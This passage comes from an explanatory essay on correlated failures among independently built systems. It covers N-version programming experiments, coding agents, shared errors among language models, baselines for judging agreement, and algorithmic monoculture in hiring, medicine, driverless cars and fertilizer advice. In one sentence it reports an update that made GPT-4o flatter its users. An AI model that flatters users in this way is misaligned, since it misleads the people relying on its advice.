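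Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair's joint failure rate is therefore no higher than the average of the rates for a pair from A and a pair from B. If those two rates are equal, mixing the methods does not increase joint failures and may reduce them a lot. If one method's rate is much lower, two versions from that method may fail together less often than a mixed pair.

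### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 conditions (such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size), and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

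Knight and Leveson first required each program to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, which is more than 100 standard deviations higher. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have had about two in common, but they had 325.

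About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer's precision is limited. Others overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line, 0° and 180°.

Programs with the same fault didn't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Many other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Checking the code for identical mistakes therefore can't replace counting joint failures.

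### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They argued that N-version programming was a rigorous process, while the experiment used classroom programs with a six-page specification and too little testing. In their own six-version study, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

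In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, and that the UCLA group had reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence. They also argued that the UCLA study's 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. They explained that the 200 tests were used to screen the programs before the experiment, after the students had done their own testing.

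The reply is partisan and quotes its critics selectively. But its main point is right, because a voter compares only outputs, not the faults behind them. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also rejected independence, and one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on it. The objection about scale is stronger. Knight and Leveson themselves wrote that their result might not extend to other programs, and their programs had at most about 1,000 lines. A more disciplined process might have produced fewer joint failures, but according to the reply, no controlled experiment had shown that it would.

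In Knight and Leveson's experiment, majority voting among three programs lowered the average failure rate from 700 inputs in a million for one program to about 40. In the NASA experiment, voting lowered the rate from 6,000 in a million to 200. Knight and Leveson criticized engineers who calculated a system's reliability by assuming that its programs failed independently, but they did not conclude that voting was useless. In their own experiment, assuming independence would have predicted about one failure in a million for the average group of three.

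### Programs written by AI agents

N-version programming stayed rare because hiring three teams to write one program is expensive. AI agents can write dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification, using five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-test screen.

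Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Some of these joint failures involved programs from different agents or in different programming languages. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much too large. If two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 units from the midpoint between them, all three fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5.

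The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that one other pair accounts for the remaining ten joint failures. In 31% of the possible groups of three, at least two programs are among those 18, so the majority fails on all 419 inputs.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three if failures were independent |
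|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 | about 700 | about 40 | about 1 |
| AI agents, 2026 | 387 | 131 | about 0.3 |

Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting cut average failures by two thirds, but more than half of the failures came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs can outvote a program like that. The typical program had no failures to remove, since 27 of the 48 never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex. A developer who had used only Codex would have gained nothing from mixing agents. That would have been hard to know in advance, because a program with the circle mistake still had a 92% chance of passing the 200-test screen.

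Results from one specification may not hold for coding in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. It excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for most models, and programs that failed any of three basic tests.

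For each pair of programs written to solve the same problem, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. The average excess was 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Even programs that failed on different tests often had the same fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of them came from one mistake in reasoning.

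Majority voting raised the share of problems solved on every test from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. Five programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, but five from the same model achieved only 24%. Changing the programming language mattered less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. Changing the model also removed only part of the correlation in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment with pairs of agents.

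No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. As in Littlewood and Miller's model, adding a weaker source can hurt performance more than its diversity helps. A developer with enough test data to identify the best model should compare any ensemble with that model, not with the average one. The percentages may not carry over to current systems, because the models in this study were small or are now dated.

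### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Code either passes a test or fails it, but on questions with several possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. A user who compares their answers will notice a problem if the wrong answers differ, but not if they match.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The largest dataset contained 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard. Another had 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. On Helm, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random.

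Accurate models agreed more in their errors than inaccurate ones. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only about two points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about five points and a shared company added nearly seven. A buyer who picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

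Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. Both results can be right because they measure different things. Strong models might seldom fail on the same questions but choose the same plausible wrong option when they do. Mistakes in a leaderboard's answer key could also make strong models' errors look more alike. If the official answer is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true one, and the leaderboard will count that as a shared error.

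Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another, as in OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT traffic. When the grader's answers served as the answer key, it accepted any wrong answer it shared. It therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked them wrong on questions that they had answered correctly and it had not. Developers can detect this by having people check a sample of the grades for each pair of models.

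In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0) had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers had probably appeared in the models' training data made almost no difference. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise, and compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that a 2014 paper reports for people.

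The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because every forecaster's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half of the questions resolve to yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. A high correlation is therefore normal when forecasts vary less than outcomes do, and does not by itself show that the models reason alike.

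All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness. Averaging their forecasts can't remove an error that goes in the same direction for all of them. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.77 would make three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

### Which baseline to compare with

A researcher needs a figure for how much models should agree before claiming that they agree too much. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that no single figure is correct. It reanalyses the two leaderboards used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Nikhil Garg also worked on.

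A small example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 800 easy and 200 hard, and their errors are independent within each type.

| Question type | Number | Each model's error rate | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 5% | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 80% | 128 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 130 |

A baseline that uses only the overall error rates predicts that both models will be wrong on 20% × 20% of the questions, or 40. The observed 130 is more than three times that number, and the correlation between the models' errors is 0.56. A baseline that also accounts for question difficulty predicts 130, so the models show no excess agreement relative to it.

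Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. Suppose that 75% of the models that get a four-option question wrong choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that get the question wrong independently will choose the same wrong option 59% of the time, which is about the figure for Helm.

Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives a model with ability a the probability

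Φ(s·a + d)

of answering a question correctly, where d is how easy the question is, s is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To cover multiple-choice tests, they treated each answer option as a separate item that a model can accept or reject. They then measured how much the models' remaining errors were correlated.

Most pairs of models had clearly correlated errors when the baselines ignored difficulty. Allowing for difficulty removed most of that correlation, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the gain from independent failures as if all tests were equally hard. They acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by analysing ordinary inputs and edge cases separately.

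However, allowing for difficulty doesn't help anyone who relies on the models. In the example, a user who runs both models and acts only when they agree will act on 860 of the 1,000 questions and be wrong on 130 of those, or 15%. If the models' errors had been independent overall, it would have been 6%. The two models share no weakness beyond the difficulty of the questions, yet the second catches only 35% of the first's errors.

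Users of different models can fail together for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different model, and every model has the error rates in the table. If all the firms face the same hard question on the same morning, about 800 of them will get a wrong answer. If the question is easy, about 50 will. Eckhardt and Lee's versions are also independent once the input is fixed, and variation in difficulty alone makes them fail together.

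The two baselines therefore serve different purposes. The simple one suits a planner who would otherwise multiply error rates, because it shows how far off that calculation will be. A researcher who wants to know whether models have become alike, for example because they learn from the same web pages, must first adjust for how difficult the questions are. A user deciding whether to pay for a second model needs neither baseline and can simply run both models on questions typical of their own use and count how often both are wrong.

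### Difficulty depends on the models in the sample

Allowing for difficulty creates a new problem because researchers infer difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose that in the small example, another kind of model would have made errors on only 5% of the 200 "hard" questions. If the dataset contains only the first kind, those questions look hard for every model, and the baseline attributes the models' agreement to difficulty. Including enough models of the other kind would show that the first kind shares a weakness.

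Jo and colleagues showed on real data that correlations between similar models can go undetected when the analysis includes only those models. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations left after allowing for difficulty looked like noise. As they added other companies' models, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. They found the same pattern with 40 random forests (models built from many decision trees) trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The forests' errors seemed unrelated until the analysis included other types of model.

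News events can make a question look hard in this way. Models that relied only on training data from before Maduro's capture would all have failed a question about it. An analyst who saw only those models' answers would call the question very hard, although anyone who had read a newspaper could have answered it. The models would have failed together because they all lacked information that they could have been given.

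A more flexible baseline can always explain more of the agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline that can use any hidden property of the questions can reproduce any pattern of joint errors without assuming any dependence between the models. They therefore advise researchers to choose the baseline on theoretical grounds, repeat the analysis with other reasonable ones, and investigate any differences.

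When the researchers followed this advice, they could not tell whether the models on Helm shared weaknesses beyond the difficulty of the questions. The Hugging Face results were clearer. When the researchers let models differ in two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to follow who had built the models and what they had built them from, rather than strengths in particular subjects. The researchers concluded that some real similarity remained. So the claim that models agree far too much depends on the baseline, but there is still evidence that models with a common origin share errors.

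### Predicting which models will err alike

If some pairs of models share fewer errors than others, a user could choose models from those pairs. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors without using test questions. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts and measured how much the texts from each pair of models had in common.

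The measure relies on file compression. A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns, so if two responses have patterns in common, they compress better together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two responses can also seem close only because they have similar lengths or use similar characters. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the bytes in each response, recalculated the distances, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts did not predict. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text.

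They then gave the models ten unrelated benchmarks and recorded how often each pair chose the same wrong answer. Their baseline accounted for the two models' error rates and for how much the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answer to each question, which addresses part of the problem Jo and colleagues describe. On all ten benchmarks, models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and for differences in meaning, and about half that with better measures of meaning. A correlation this weak is of little use for predicting how often any particular pair will share wrong answers.

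A small advantage per pair can add up in a group of five. The researchers took the 200 groups with the most varied writing, out of about 500,000 possible groups, and compared them with groups of similar accuracy:

| Majority vote of five models, per 100 questions | Groups with varied writing | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

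Choosing models this way removed about one wrong answer in ten. When four of the five models had to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The comparison was only between groups, so it does not show that five varied models beat the best single one. The method is still attractive for screening, because a user can apply it to any models without questions with known answers.

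### Bad updates and a second vendor

All of these experiments hold the models or programs fixed and vary the inputs. They show how well a second model protects against hard inputs, but not against a bad update to either model. Independence is much more plausible for updates, because two companies normally develop and release them separately. Suppose each company's model gives wrong answers to everyone on one day in 10,000. If these bad days are independent, they will coincide about once in 100 million days, even if the models share most of their errors on ordinary days.

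The protection from comparing two models depends on how separate they are. Anthropic's faulty instruction to Claude Code affected three of the company's models, but a model from another company would not have received it. The comparison also has to detect the relevant difference. When OpenAI's update made GPT-4o flatter its users, another company's model might have given more sober advice. But two chatbots seldom word their advice alike, so a program that only checked for identical answers would have raised an alarm almost every time.

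A second model may give false reassurance about recent events. Two models without web search whose training data predated Maduro's capture would both have denied it, and the user would have taken their agreement as confirmation. For such questions, a model that searches the web adds more protection than one that doesn't, whichever companies made them.

Comparing two models can expose a wrong answer as a disagreement, but it doesn't show which answer is right. On a day when one of the models is bad, every user who makes the comparison will need a fallback at once. Someone has to work out which model to trust, and if the users depend on the same few experts for that, they will have to queue, as the cars in San Francisco did.

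## Whether it is worse for everyone to rely on one model

Models from different companies share many errors but not all, so it still matters whether users rely on one model or several. Researchers call it a monoculture when all or most decision-makers in a domain rely on the same model, and a polyculture when they rely on different ones. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. Critics argue that even without such a disaster, sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions and lead every decision-maker to reject the same people. Defenders answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one, however many algorithms employers use.

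### How a more accurate algorithm can leave both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is slightly more accurate. The two human evaluators rank candidates independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

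Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, the probability of a ranking falls by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, the humans put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59% of the time. The average value of the people hired is then:

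| | Both firms use human evaluators | Both firms use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First hire | $142,900 | $146,600 |
| Second hire | $105,400 | $100,000 |
| Average per firm | $124,100 | $123,300 |

The algorithm makes the first hire worth $3,700 more but the second worth $5,400 less. With a shared ranking, the second firm always gets that ranking's second choice. With independent rankings, the two evaluators disagree about the best candidate in four cases out of seven, and the second firm then gets its own first choice. In those cases, an evaluator's first choice is worth about $9,500 more, on average, than its second.

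Each firm does better with the algorithm, whichever evaluator the other firm uses. If the other firm uses the algorithm, a firm averages $123,300 with the algorithm and $123,000 without it. If the other firm uses a human, the algorithm raises the average from $124,100 to $127,200. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and average $123,300, slightly less than the $124,100 they would average if it didn't exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road slows all traffic because each driver picks the fastest route.

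They prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect, provided two conditions hold. First, when two evaluators disagree about the best candidate, each one's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other ranking models don't always. In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one case with 15 candidates, the firm that hired second did better with a shared ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

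The losses are usually small. In the example, each firm loses 0.7%, and the paradox arises only if the algorithm's factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, one firm would rather keep its human evaluator, and above it the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss from sharing. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551.

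In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that if no firm can gain by changing its source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half what it would be under the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.)

The reason depends on how many of the people hired under the best arrangement are still available when each firm's turn comes in the actual market. If firms that hired earlier have taken at least half of these people's value, those firms already hold half of the best possible total. Otherwise, at least half of the value is still available. Each firm could then switch to the advice it would use under the best arrangement, and together these switches would be worth at least half of the best total. Since no firm gains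 by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

This is a limit on the worst case, not an estimate, and losing half of a market's value would still be serious. The proof also assumes that, for any two candidates, each source of advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. A distribution shift that made a shared algorithm systematically prefer the worse candidates would violate that assumption, and the loss has no limit if the violation can be arbitrarily large.

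### One person rejected by everyone

A separate objection is that shared errors can leave some candidates with no offers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two out of ten excellent candidates, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, but if each rejects a different pair, every candidate gets at least two.

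The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made an influential version of this argument in 2022. They object to one algorithm excluding a person across a whole sector, even if those excluded do not belong to any recognisable group. In later work, Creel argues that the excluded could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Creel would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* likewise holds that people with a claim to some good have a weighty complaint if they never had a chance of getting it.

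In this argument the users are the employers, but the harm falls on the applicants. A rejection also isn't necessarily a failure, since the applicant may be unsuited to the job.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this pattern "outcome homogenization". They measured it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In their experiments, systems trained on more of the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Building systems from the same pretrained model had mixed effects.

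Toups and colleagues then looked for the pattern in commercial products. They used an audit of image, speech and text systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022, with three competing systems for each task. All three were wrong together far more often than their separate error rates predict:

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
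|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| Recognising emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Judging the sentiment of text (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Improving a system did little for the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved, cases that both competitors got wrong made up on average only 10% of the errors it fixed, although they had made up 27% of its earlier errors. On one text dataset, Amazon's system started getting 78 of these cases right and 78 others wrong.

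These systems are long out of date, and the baseline ignores how hard each case is. Toups and colleagues chose that baseline deliberately, because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another kind or for a person. They also compared products from separate companies, so their figures measure how much exclusion remains in a polyculture, not how much a monoculture would add.

### The hiring algorithms of 156 employers

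*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a shared vendor. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, and the model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

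This was a partial monoculture. Only 42 models served more than one employer, but 12 of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who applied for several jobs in a year was therefore assessed by different models on largely the same data.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4% received none. The models rejected an average of 41.8% of applications. If rejections had been independent across positions at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions and 0.02% of those who applied for ten would have received no recommendation. The researchers' more exact baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, was also below the observed rate for every number of applications.

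For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralized algorithmic screening.

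The comparison doesn't establish that, because the economists had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Ten employers who judged real applicants independently and well would still tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability and acknowledge that this affects their finding. Jo and colleagues found the same problem with test questions, which vary in difficulty much as applicants vary in quality.

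To better gauge how far the exclusion reached, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 of the applicants with each of 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, but real applicants apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. In a simulation where applicants chose at random among positions connected to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent.

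Pooling the data also hid racial disparities in individual positions. US guidelines treat a hiring procedure as suspect if it selects one racial group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which is well within the guideline. When the researchers analysed each position separately, about 11% of positions failed to meet the guideline for Black applicants.

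Language models may now take over some of these decisions. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 of them on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models made similar predictions, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt somewhat varied even a single model's predictions. This is reassuring if decision-makers choose among many models. However, rejection by all 50 models is a far stricter condition than rejection by the three or four that an applicant might actually encounter, and the study does not show what happens if most employers choose the same model.

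### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture need not exclude more people at all. Raghavan was also one of the authors of the 2021 paper. Their reply to the objection from exclusion rests on these premises:

1. What matters to candidates is mainly whether they get a job, not whether a human reads their application.
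2. Every firm fills its vacancies, and nobody holds more than one job.
3. The numbers of jobs and candidates do not depend on how many algorithms the firms use.

The same number of people therefore end up without a job in either case. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten are left out.

Creel would reject the first premise, because Creel thinks people have had a chance only if the algorithm passes them on to a human. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying that a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They grant that an interview can benefit even someone who doesn't get the job, by giving them practice and confidence.

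A shared ranking does not lead to rejection everywhere if firms fill their vacancies. Once one firm hires the top candidate, the candidate ranked second becomes the next firm's top choice. A shared ranking would exclude more people if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but only because firms in a polyculture would then offer more jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect.

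They illustrate the point with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share a ranking, C is left out when that ranking puts C last, as two of the six possible rankings do. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is left out if the first firm ranks A top (two of its six rankings) and the second prefers B to C (three of its six). That gives six pairs, and swapping A and B gives another six. C is therefore left out in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one in three, the same as with a shared ranking.

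That calculation treats every ranking as equally likely, so it assumes that the firms know nothing about the candidates. When rankings carry information, the same number of people are left out, but which people they are changes. In the earlier example, one of the three candidates always goes without a job. That person is the best candidate 12.9% of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% if both use human evaluators. The fixed-jobs argument and Kleinberg and Raghavan's result are therefore compatible.

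The argument also changes how to read the pymetrics figures. Pymetrics can recommend any number of applicants, because it recommends everyone who scores above 0.5. Although 4% of people were turned down for all ten positions, this doesn't show that more people were unemployed as a result, because if the employers filled the same number of jobs, other applicants got them.

However, firms do not always fill their vacancies. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, analyse the congestion that results when firms with the same ranking interview the same applicants. They show that the loss can shrink greatly if firms anticipate this congestion and choose strategically instead of following the algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan mention congestion as a small caveat.

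### The same people, year after year

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the time people spend unemployed can be distributed in different ways. If ten people out of 100 are out of work each year, then over ten years everyone could be unemployed for one year, or the same ten people could be unemployed for all ten. Critics fear that a monoculture would produce the second pattern.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications, and that a polyculture can also leave out the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving out B. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again.

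The example shows that repeated exclusion is possible in a polyculture, but not that it is as common as in a monoculture. The records from pymetrics also show that a widely used system can be slow to change. Pymetrics reused game results for 330 days, so an applicant who learned new skills in January might still be judged on the same results in November. Hedden and Raghavan conclude only that it is far from clear which system would vary more, and the available data are not enough to answer the question. To answer it, a study would have to follow the same people for several years and record who was hired.

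They are also not persuaded by the complaint that some people never had a chance. Even if fairness required giving people chances in proportion to merit, a polyculture would not necessarily come closer to this. If two people deserved chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first person the job for certain would be closer to those figures than tossing a coin.

### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan concede more about the quality of decisions. They accept that several algorithms whose errors are partly independent together contain more information about the candidates than any one of them. But they point out that a single shared system could use all of that information, for example by averaging the algorithms' scores. They call this an ensemble.

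To test the idea, they simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true value had a standard deviation of 1. Each algorithm's score was the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ensemble hired the best people, the polyculture did almost as well, and an ordinary monoculture did worst. This is expected, since averaging ten independent scores reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.16. If the algorithms' errors are correlated, both the ensemble and the polyculture lose part of their advantage.

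A monoculture might also never discover good candidates it had underrated. If the first few recruiters ignore someone's profile, a shared platform may stop showing it. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate groups that each learned from their own experience found the better of two options more often than one group that shared everything. But in a simulated hiring market, an ensemble that pooled all the firms' initial information made better hires over time than the polyculture and identified the best candidates about equally well.

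They admit that an ensemble may be impractical. Somebody would have to pay for the separate algorithms and persuade their owners to share them. If the independent judgements came from hundreds of hiring managers instead, collecting them would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

An ensemble is also still a single point of failure. If a bad update corrupts the average or the server that computes it, every user receives the wrong ranking at the same time. Hedden and Raghavan mention the analogy with crop failure, but their defence of monoculture answers objections about exclusion, personal agency and information, and does not address sudden shared failures.

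### Harms without a quota

The fixed-jobs argument also does not apply where one person's good outcome takes nothing from anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking probably would exclude more people. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work.

One patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's, so the total number of misdiagnosed patients can fall. Suppose a model misses a disease in 10% of the patients who have it. If two clinics use that model on the same scan, the second clinic misses the same patients as the first, and 10% remain undiagnosed after both visits. If the second clinic used an equally good model with independent errors, only 1% would remain undiagnosed. Patients who visit only one clinic have a 10% risk of a missed diagnosis in both cases.

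A polyculture is not necessarily better for these patients. If the alternatives to the shared model each missed 30% of cases, two independent ones would both miss the same case 9% of the time. That is barely better than the shared model's 10%, and anyone who saw only one doctor would be much worse off. Real second opinions are not independent either. Toups and colleagues compared dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists on the same images and found that the dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous. But the models agreed more on darker skin than on lighter skin, whether they were right or wrong, and the dermatologists showed no such difference.

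The number of accidents isn't fixed, and their timing matters as well as their number. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and can respond to 20 crashes a day. Each driving model fails on one day in 100, and on that day 10% of the cars that use it crash.

| | One model in all 1,000 cars | Ten models in 100 cars each |
|---|---|---|
| Average crashes per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with any crashes | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10 |
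| Crashes when one model has a bad day | 100 | 10 |
| Days with more than 20 crashes | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 8,800 |

If the ten models fail independently of one another, they cause just as many crashes on average as one model would, but almost never overwhelm the emergency services. If a snowstorm made all ten fail at once, the city would be no better off than with one.

For some losses, a single model is safer. If the city would ban all driverless cars after any crash, it would impose the ban about ten times as often with ten models as with one. Relying on one model is worse when each additional simultaneous failure does more damage than the last, but better when the first failure does most of the damage.

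### Fertilizer errors that add up

*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) analyses a case where the correlation between errors itself causes the loss. If one farm uses too much fertilizer and its neighbour too little, each bears a private cost, but the total amount in the area may be about right. If a shared model's recommendation is too high for every farm, the errors add up.

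The analysis splits each recommendation's error into a part common to all farms with the same model and a part specific to the farm. Let r be the average squared error, s the common part's share of it, and q₁, q₂ and so on the shares of farms that use each model. If n farms use equally accurate models whose common errors are independent, the expected loss is

(r/2) × [1 + λ(s Σqₘ² + (1 − s)/n)].

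The 1 in the bracket stands for the farms' private costs, and λ for the weight of the combined error relative to them. As in the formula for a lender's default rate, the farm-specific errors average out as n grows and the common ones do not. The sum Σqₘ², which measures concentration, is 1 if every farm uses the same model and 1/3 if three models have equal shares.

With λ = 20 and s = 0.25, the term in brackets is about 6 for one model and 2.7 for three, so dividing the farms equally among three models would reduce the loss by more than half. Each farm would still follow only one model, and its own errors would be as large as before.

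When some models are less accurate, spreading the farms has a price. For a large number of farms, moving some of them from the best model to another one reduces the total loss if

λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2s r₁),

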